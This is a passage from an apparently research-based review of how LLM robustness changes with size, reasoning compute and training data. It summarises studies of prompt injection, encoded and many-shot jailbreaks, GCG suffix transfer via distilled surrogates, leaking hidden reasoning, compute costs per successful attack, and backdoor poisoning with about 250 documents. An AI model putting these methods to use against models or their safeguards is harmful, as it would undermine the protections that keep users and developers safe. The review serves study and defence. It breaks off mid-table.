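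Prompt injection also relies on a skill, because a model has to recognise an instruction to be diverted by it. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of the 11 winning tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, and that text contained one. Performance on this task improved at first as models got larger, then got worse.

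Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google had already tested the winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, performance fell and then recovered as the models grew. Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor task instead of the real one, and large ones can ignore the distractor.

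If hidden instructions work like distractors, models of middling ability should be the most vulnerable. But prompt injection was one of the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse as model size increased. With one solved example in the prompt, performance recovered at the largest size, but the largest model still did little or no better than the smallest. Most of the models in the contest were not trained to follow instructions, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots.

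Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested more recent models on a practical task. Some search systems use a language model to put documents in order of relevance. The attacker adds text to a document that either orders the model to choose it or redefines what counts as relevant. When the models had to choose between two documents and the added text came at the end of one, the attacks succeeded this often:

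| Model | Direct order | Changed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Google's Gemma-3 models were much more vulnerable at larger sizes, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed no steady trend. The smallest Gemma-3 model looks safe only because it ranks documents poorly. With no attack, it scored 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, well below the 0.51 of a simple keyword search. But the 4-billion-parameter model ranked documents well, scoring 0.67, and was still much harder to attack than the two larger Gemma-3 models.

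Better rankers also start with higher scores, so they could look more vulnerable when damage is measured as a drop in score. This can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3, because the larger models also had lower final scores. Averaged over the attacks, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 0.41, while the two larger models' scores fell to about 0.17. The Qwen3 models all ended up between 0.19 and 0.30, so the larger models' bigger drops mostly reflect their higher starting scores.

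A good ranker doesn't have to be easy to attack. Two older Google models from the Flan-T5 family scored 0.66 and 0.69 without an attack, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, yet attacks succeeded on only about 3% of the comparisons the models could complete. Yin and colleagues suspect that the models' design protects them, because one part of the network reads the whole text in both directions before another part writes the answer, but they did not test this. They also call their measurements of ranking quality unrealistic, because the attacker knew which documents were irrelevant and could alter all of them.

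### Reworded requests and the Gemma-3 family

The same family got less safe with size on *SSP-Bench* (2026), a very different test. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil generated 1,768 new harmful requests, partly from records of real AI incidents, and had a judge model label the replies. The Gemma-3 models gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of requests at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. An older benchmark with fixed questions had shown almost no difference between the smallest and largest models.

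These requests were only mildly adversarial. Some used a disguise, such as a claim that the model's safety limits were switched off, and about half were altered versions of other requests. But nobody searched for wording that would defeat a particular model. The results are therefore better evidence of how often each model refuses an unfamiliar harmful request than of how much effort is needed to break it.

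Deniz and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the 27-billion-parameter model often gave an ethical disclaimer and then the full harmful answer. In one of their examples, the smallest model didn't refuse either, but its advice was too general to count as unsafe. Some of the smallest model's apparent safety therefore comes from a lack of skill, which is a problem for any comparison of this kind. The smallest model was also a little more cautious overall, declining 3.7% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.3% for the largest model.

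The size of the effect is uncertain. The 27-billion-parameter model's safety rate is 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in an appendix that compares two judges. Other models' figures also differ between the two, by at most about 26 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. The percentages for each type of harm also imply that the Gemma-3 models were tested on a different set of requests from the rest, so their rates aren't comparable with those of other families.

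Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that were unsafe stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters. Larger models can therefore become more capable without becoming less safe on these requests, and the Gemma-3 trend is probably due as much to Google's training choices as to size.

### When understanding helps the defender

A model that can decode a request can also detect that it is harmful. In the Base64 tests, for example, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time when only the request was encoded, nearly as often as it refused plain requests. The attack worked much better when the reply also had to be encoded. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt took this as a sign that refusal depends partly on the words the model has already written, which were now encoded too.

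For any one encoding, greater model capability should help the attacker only up to a point. Once a model understands nearly every encoded request, the attack's success depends on how often the model refuses what it understands. Refusals should carry over to encoded requests if safety training taught the model to respond to meaning, but they won't if it mainly learned to recognise familiar wording.

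New skills also make new attacks possible. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of requests in another simple cipher, so that attack could become more effective on a successor that read the cipher fluently. Attackers can also combine methods. One combination of several tricks, including Base64, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, but attacks of this kind failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't follow them. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills, so developers can't write safety examples for all of them, and an attacker needs only one that the training missed.

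Many-shot attacks are harder to defend against, because a model that learns better from examples also learns the harmful pattern better. There is no obvious level of ability at which this stops. But the success of the warnings suggests that Claude 2.0 could recognise the attack when the prompt drew attention to it. A developer may therefore get more protection by prompting or training a model to use the understanding it already has than by waiting for a more capable one.

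### Filters that understand less than the model

Developers often add a separate filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Because the filter has to check every message, they have a strong incentive to use a smaller, cheaper model for it. But a filter that can't decode Base64 will miss a harmful request encoded that way, while the main model can decode it easily. If the reply is encoded too, the filter will also miss the harm there.

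Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Listing known codes is a hard way to close the gap, because a capable model can help find new ones. When the team asked models to disguise requests in a form they could still understand, Claude came up with Base64 on its own and GPT-4 used Spanish with some letters replaced by numbers.

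A weak filter could instead block everything it can't read. That would stop many encoded attacks, but it would also block programmers who send ordinary encoded data and people who write in languages it can't process. It would not stop a request that looks innocent to the filter but has a harmful meaning only the main model can work out.

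## Longer reasoning as a defence

A small filter can miss harm that the main model would detect, so the main model can do the checking instead. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens, before they answer. They can use these steps to interpret a request and check it against their rules.

A developer can make a model reason for longer at run time without retraining it. Adversarial training requires some idea of which attacks to expect, and it often makes a model worse at ordinary work, whereas longer reasoning usually makes it better. However, adversarial training happens once, while longer reasoning uses extra compute on every request, including harmless ones.

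In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) say that to respond safely under attack, a model must separate instructions from data, have clear rules, know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last requirement. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but can't repair a badly written law.

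### Attack budget against reasoning compute

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. Most of the tasks had one clearly correct answer. In the mathematics tasks, the prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two markers and solve a problem. The attacker wrote the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. In a browsing task, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word. The team did no adversarial training for these tasks.

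The attacks included many-shot prompts and prompts written by a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 tries. A white-box attack used soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that the attacker optimises and feeds to the target model in place of words.

The results are plotted as maps, with the defender's reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, the attacker's budget on the vertical axis and colour showing the attack's success rate. Readers can see how the success rate changes as either quantity grows while the other stays fixed. Unlike the log-log plots of Howe and colleagues, the maps can't show whether the attacker's or the defender's compute has to grow faster, because the attacker's budget is measured in tokens, tries or optimisation steps rather than compute.

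Longer many-shot attacks on the mathematics tasks worked more often, but at every length their success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by 7, the success rate sometimes rose before it fell, probably because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern with very little reasoning.

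Soft-token attacks were harder to stop. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested. An ordinary customer can't send soft tokens, so this attack is closer to a worst case than a practical threat.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other four levels:

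| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level doubled the work for a human attacker, which is useful but far from enough to stop every attack. Levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard to break directly, and with only 20 successes per level, small differences could be due to chance.

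### Where more reasoning did not help

An attacker that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent. The model then answered a question that might break no rule, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request. In a related test, the model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without being caught. When asked how people had done so in the past, it described common kinds of plagiarism, and the grader counted this as harmful.

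Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to ambiguous rules and a mismatched grader rather than weak robustness, which is reasonable for the plagiarism example. But someone who gets useful information through innocent-looking questions has still succeeded, and longer reasoning about the same rules won't prevent that. Reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, where scores improved almost steadily with compute.

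An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. The team found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also linked to successful attacks. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The model may have got stuck in unproductive loops, or the hardest cases may have caused both the long reasoning and the failures.

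### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning by budget forcing. If a model reached its token limit, they made it answer at once, and if it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

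As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, Alibaba's QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of prompt injections to ignoring about 75%. It protected a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time at the lowest limit and about 80% at the highest. The prompts for the injection test explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions, so the models had a clear rule to check. More reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

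The improvement took a lot of compute. With a limit of 160 times as many reasoning tokens, QwQ-32B's failure rate on prompt injection fell only from about 65% to 25%, a factor of 2.6.

These figures cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead, they found that longer reasoning made every kind of failure more common. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of injection tests with clean reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. In the test with secrets, the share fell by roughly 60%.

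The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tries, with tokens in place of tries. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the total risk grows like this:

| Reasoning tokens | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 16,000 | 80% |

In practice, leaks at different tokens aren't independent, since a model that hasn't leaked a secret in 1,000 tokens may be unlikely to leak it later. But extending the reasoning can't undo an earlier leak, so the total chance of a leak never falls as the reasoning gets longer.

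How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A prompt injection usually has to change the model's answer or action to succeed, so an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning does little harm. But an attacker who wants a secret succeeds if it appears anywhere they can read, including the reasoning. Visible reasoning can also contain harmful instructions that the final answer leaves out.

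Hiding the reasoning removes most, but not all, of this risk. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use tools while they reason, so an injection can cause harm before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated such tools and found that Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. A constant chance of failure of about 1 in 57,000 per token would produce that drop.

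### Reasoning about an image the model has misread

Extra reasoning did much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that it reduced attack success only from 46% to 39% against a version of o1 that accepts images. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute at run time helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If a model badly misreads an altered image, more reasoning won't help it apply a rule to that image.

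In one of their demonstrations, they gave three vision models an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the image from each model's description. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude could not identify the bird from that, however long it reasoned. The most robust model described a black bird that was possibly a duck. Claude identified the coot from this description, but only when it reasoned for longer.

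To test the hypothesis, the team used three versions of a vision model called LLaVA, with no, light and heavy adversarial training. A white-box attacker altered images to make the model name the wrong shape, colour or texture. The defence was a rule telling the model to trust an accompanying sentence, such as one saying that a ball is round, if the image contradicted it. The team repeated the sentence to make the model use more compute, and counted how many steps the attack needed, averaged over 12 tests:

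| Adversarial training | Permitted change per colour value | No rule | Sentence given once | Sentence given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| None | 64 of 255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 16 of 255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Light | 64 of 255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64 of 255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the smaller limit, the attack never broke the heavily trained model within 100 steps. At the larger limit, stating and repeating the rule added about 38 steps to the attack on that model and only one to the attack on the untrained model, as the hypothesis predicts. But about two thirds of the 38 steps came from stating the rule, and the rest from repeating it. Repeating a sentence is also a crude substitute for reasoning.

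The team therefore also tested InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, on images made to fool other models. Thousands of reasoning tokens helped it little until the team adversarially trained the part that processes images. But more robust models didn't always gain more from reasoning. Some versions of the training produced a more robust model that gained little, perhaps because the training had already provided most of the possible benefit.

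Size did not make up for a lack of this training. When McDonald and colleagues asked models to describe an attacked image before classifying it, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, rose only from 27.0% to 27.5%. On unaltered images, its accuracy rose by five percentage points.

### Thinking switched on and off

Many developers let users switch reasoning on or off in the same model, which allows a more direct comparison than testing different models. The results from 2025 conflict. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often with reasoning on in almost every case. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests and found that reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. In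 *SafeRBench* (2025), however, reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer. It made only the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) less safe.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that thinking can change how readily a model refuses without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models on harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B and two others became more willing to answer both kinds, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make it look as if thinking makes Qwen3-8B less safe and GPT-OSS-20B safer.

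For 70% to 97% of requests, thinking didn't change the usual outcome. Ri and colleagues could often use a model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether it would refuse, with balanced accuracy of up to 88% (guessing would give 50%). Once they fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. All four models were moderate in size, so reasoning may affect the outcome more in larger ones.

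Longer reasoning seems to help more when the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful goals into fragments that a model had to put together. With no other text in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Across prompts of different lengths, the figures were 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4%. At low effort, the model usually combined the fragments but did not recognise that the result was harmful. Some of the gain may still come from a greater tendency to refuse, as in the smaller GPT-OSS model.

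The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model devoted more of its reasoning to safety when it refused than when a jailbreak succeeded. This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the refusals, because a model that was already going to refuse would also write more about safety. When Ri and colleagues used RAPO's training method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, the model answered 17.7% of harmful requests, down from 70.6%, but refused 49.9% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%.

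Commercial models show no consistent benefit either. On plain harmful requests, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.45% without extended thinking and 99.06% with it, a difference within the margins of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares the two modes under prompt injection, without separate safeguards:

| Attack success | Opus 4.6, thinking on / off | Opus 4.5, on / off | Sonnet 4.5, on / off |
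|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per goal | 0% / 0% | 10.0% / 17.5% | 70.0% / 87.5% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% / 20.0% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 41.8% / 19.0% |
| Browser use, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.1% / 2.8% | 18.8% / 16.2% | 54.2% / 49.4% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in the coding tests wherever attacks succeeded at all, but doubled it against Sonnet 4.5 in computer use. On a separate benchmark with 19 scenarios, attackers who had 100 attempts broke Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic could not explain the result because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses. It has since replaced that benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on the new one only with thinking on.

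Attack success rates mostly differ much more between models than between the same model with and without thinking. In browser use without thinking, attacks succeeded in 49.4% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 2.8% against Opus 4.6. Turning thinking on changed the rate by at most about five percentage points for any of the three models.

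## Attacks built on one model and used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker carries out a search like GCG on a surrogate, a model they can run themselves, and uses the target only to try out the result. If an attack found on a small open model also works on a large closed one, the attacker avoids most of the compute that a search against the large model would need. Size then gives little protection against such attacks, unless they transfer less often to larger models.

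### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers showed in 2014 and 2015 that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues showed this again in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), using ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel changes designed for some of the networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the rest. Allowing larger changes made the attack stronger on the networks it was designed for but didn't help it transfer.

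Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and showed that its strings could transfer between chatbots. They searched for a single string that worked on 25 harmful requests and on several open models at once. The models were two sizes of Vicuna (7 and 13 billion parameters) and, for one string, two of Guanaco as well. The team then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent them to commercial models of the time:

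| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth string was the other three joined together. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). For PaLM 2, the team counted an attack as successful if any of eight replies was harmful, which makes its rates look higher than the others.

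Over a 500-step search, the attack string's success on the closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the string still fitted the open models at least as well. It had started to depend on quirks of the open models that other models didn't share.

Later work found this kind of transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG strings on 13 open models and used a judge model to check the responses for harmful content. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime. Strings optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Strings also didn't transfer in either direction between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

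Much of this failure arose because some models were hard to break even with attacks built on them. For example, strings made on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Panfilov and colleagues also found unusually robust, raised that version's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. The models that resisted best had preference training, such as RLHF, whereas models trained only on example answers were much easier to attack.

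### Attacks on the input and attacks on internal signals

Whether an attack can transfer also depends on where it acts. Gupta and colleagues compare attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, with attacks on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from that input. In their simplest example, a network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of input x and w turns it into an answer. A second network computes exactly the same outputs but with its representation rotated at random. Any change to x then has the same effect on both networks. The best internal change for the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, only about

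√(2 / (πH))

times as large, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. For H = 4,096, a common width for models with about 7 billion parameters, that is 1.2%. Half the time the effect is also in the wrong direction.

The experiments fit the prediction, although real models don't differ by random rotations. Soft-token attacks, which act on internal signals, mostly had no effect on other language models of the same width. The same reasoning may explain why, in two 2024 studies, image jailbreaks did not transfer between chat models that read images. These models convert an image into internal signals before the language part uses it. GCG text strings made on two of these models did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100%, and tended to work better on models built around the same language model.

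### Small to large and large to small

Studies from 2026 compare transfer within and across families. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, made prompt injections with GCG on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tried them on larger and closed models. The targets were acting as agents with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) instead trained attackers to jailbreak a model over several turns of conversation. The table gives results for GCG strings meant to work on many tasks, and for the trained attackers' first attempts:

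| Attack | Built on (success there) | Used on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG injection | Qwen3 4B (47.5%) | Qwen3 32B | 36.0% |
| GCG injection | Qwen3 4B (47.5%) | Qwen3 235B | 29.6% |
| GCG injection | Qwen3 4B (47.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GCG injection | Qwen3 4B (47.5%) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% |
| Conversation | gpt-oss-20b (84.1%) | gpt-oss-120b | 75.5% |
| Conversation | Gemma 3 27B (76.5%) | Gemma 3 4B | 80.5% |
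| Conversation | Gemma 3 27B (76.5%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% |

For GCG injections, switching to a different model family mattered far more than model size. A Qwen3 target with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model still followed the injection more than half as often as the source did. These rates are somewhat inflated because Hofer and colleagues only transferred attacks that had worked at least once on the source. Compared with these attacks, strings made for a single task succeeded more often on the source (61.3%) but less often on the 32-billion-parameter model (24.7%), which again suggests that narrowly fitted attacks transfer poorly.

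The conversational attacks transferred much better, even to closed models. They work through the meaning of ordinary language, and an attacker that writes its messages during the conversation can adjust to the target, which a fixed string can't do. Model family still made a difference. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on only 43.2% of requests to gpt-oss-20b and 45.3% of those to Llama 3.1 8B.

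Attacks seem to transfer more easily from a harder target to an easier one than the other way round. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that its largest open target was much less vulnerable to attacks discovered on other models, and recommends larger open models as surrogates. Using a larger surrogate saves an attacker less compute, because searching for attacks on it takes more.

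Transfer from large models to small ones might also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explores whether a small model's response to a request could help detect a jailbreak before the request reaches the main model. In its example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m. But OPT-125m never had safety training, so its unsafe reply is weak evidence that the jailbreak transferred.

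Results on recent closed models vary with the attack. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5 14B that succeeded on 20.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below their success on several open models. *ContextualJailbreak* reports high success on closed frontier models for 40 attacks developed on one open model. In CyberScoop's September 2026 programme *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper and runs Gray Swan, discussed jailbreaks that had transferred from small open models to frontier systems. The programme's summary includes no model names or success rates, and its description fits the 2023 result. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about current systems. They suggest that GCG strings built on a small model now rarely work on frontier models, but that attacks in ordinary language sometimes do.

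### Similar representations and distilled surrogates

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes two models vulnerable to the same attacks. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and compared all 380 pairings of source and target. They measured similarity by how often the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

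*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that, within a family, model similarity and GCG transfer rose together very closely (a rank correlation of 0.91). Across families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models shared slightly fewer attacks. Similarity is therefore a poor guide for choosing a surrogate from another family. *AnchorRep* measured how often GCG strings transferred, whereas Angell and colleagues tested how predictable transfer was, using ready-made jailbreaks.

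Angell and colleagues also made surrogates more similar to their targets through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. They collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the surrogate on them, mixed with the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests. Training Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target in all three pairs of models tested, as did new GCG strings made on the surrogate.

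Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation of this kind may have been one reason why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models in 2023, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation also lets attackers build a better surrogate without sending the target anything suspicious. They pay for the answers and the training once and can then use the surrogate for any number of attacks.

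A developer can try to make its model less similar to the available surrogates. Wertheizer and colleagues trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, which took 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU. Transferred GCG attacks then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five, compared with 36% on the most vulnerable model before training. The defence did much less against TAP, which queries the target directly. TAP succeeded on 42% of requests to the protected version of Llama 3, compared with 50% before.

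### The cost of a transferred attack

*Risk Under Pressure*, the study that measured jailbreaks in FLOPs, includes one surrogate experiment. It generated GCG strings on a small model and tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. With up to ten tries per request, the attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate levelled off after the first few tries.

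The paper names two surrogates for the same experiment. The surrogate is Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the DPO version) in the description of the experiment, but Qwen2.5 with half a billion in the results, tables and figures. The compute figures fit Qwen2.5. The paper reports 4.9 broken HarmBench requests per 1,000 TFLOPs, which at a 15% success rate implies about 31 TFLOPs per attempted request. That is about right for a GCG search on the Qwen model, but far too little for one on the Tulu model, which took hundreds of TFLOPs to break directly.

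To compare a transferred attack with a direct one, let S be the search compute per request, T the compute for the tries on the target, and t the share of requests on which the transfer works. Then

compute per success = S/t + T/t.

Here S is about 31 TFLOPs. A 250-token reply from Qwen3-8B takes 4 TFLOPs, so ten tries take 40. On HarmBench, that gives 71/0.15, or about 470 TFLOPs per success. The study didn't run direct attacks on Qwen3-8B, but its efficiency figures for Qwen3-4B can be doubled to allow for the larger model:

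| Attack on Qwen3-8B | HarmBench (TFLOPs per success) | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 470 | 1,200 |
| Direct GCG (estimate) | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| Direct templates (estimate) | 90 | 100 |

Transfer cuts the compute of a GCG attack by a factor of roughly three to five, even though most transferred strings fail. By this estimate, transfer would stop saving compute if it worked on fewer than about 3% of requests. But the template attack takes less than a fifth of the compute of the transferred attack, and it needs neither a surrogate nor the target's weights. These figures are rough because the 31 TFLOPs may already include some of the tries, and a larger model may take more tries to break.

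Attacking the target directly also worked better in Hofer and colleagues' tests on GPT-5. GCG injections built on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time, while TAP, which queried GPT-5 during the search, averaged about 4.5%. On the open model Qwen3-4B, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using gradients, so access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage beyond unlimited private attempts.

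An attacker can further reduce the search compute per success by reusing a string. Hofer and colleagues needed 21.9 hours on one GPU to make an injection for many tasks, and 1.5 hours to make one for a single task. If both worked equally well, the general one would save compute from the fifteenth task on. With enough reuse, S/t shrinks to almost nothing, and most of the attacker's compute goes to T/t, the tries on the target. T/t rises with the target's size, but in the Qwen3-8B example it is only about 270 TFLOPs per success.

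## Poisoned training data: about 250 documents at every size tested

Jailbreaks, prompt injections and transferred strings act on a finished model, whereas data poisoning acts on the text a model learns from. Larger models seemed likely to be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text, so the same number of planted documents makes up a tenth as large a share, and the clean text might overwhelm their effect.

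Earlier researchers had assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. In a 2024 study of poisoned pretraining, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the training data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. But there was also reason to expect the opposite, because larger models are more sample-efficient. They learn more from each example, and this could apply to poisoned examples too.

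### The same number of bad documents in 72 models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents constant, rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they trained every version three times, for 72 models in total.

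The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be detected only after safety training, because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't refuse harmful requests.

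To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably degraded.

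The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every size, most consistently in the runs with 500. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need for a 0.1% share:

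| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
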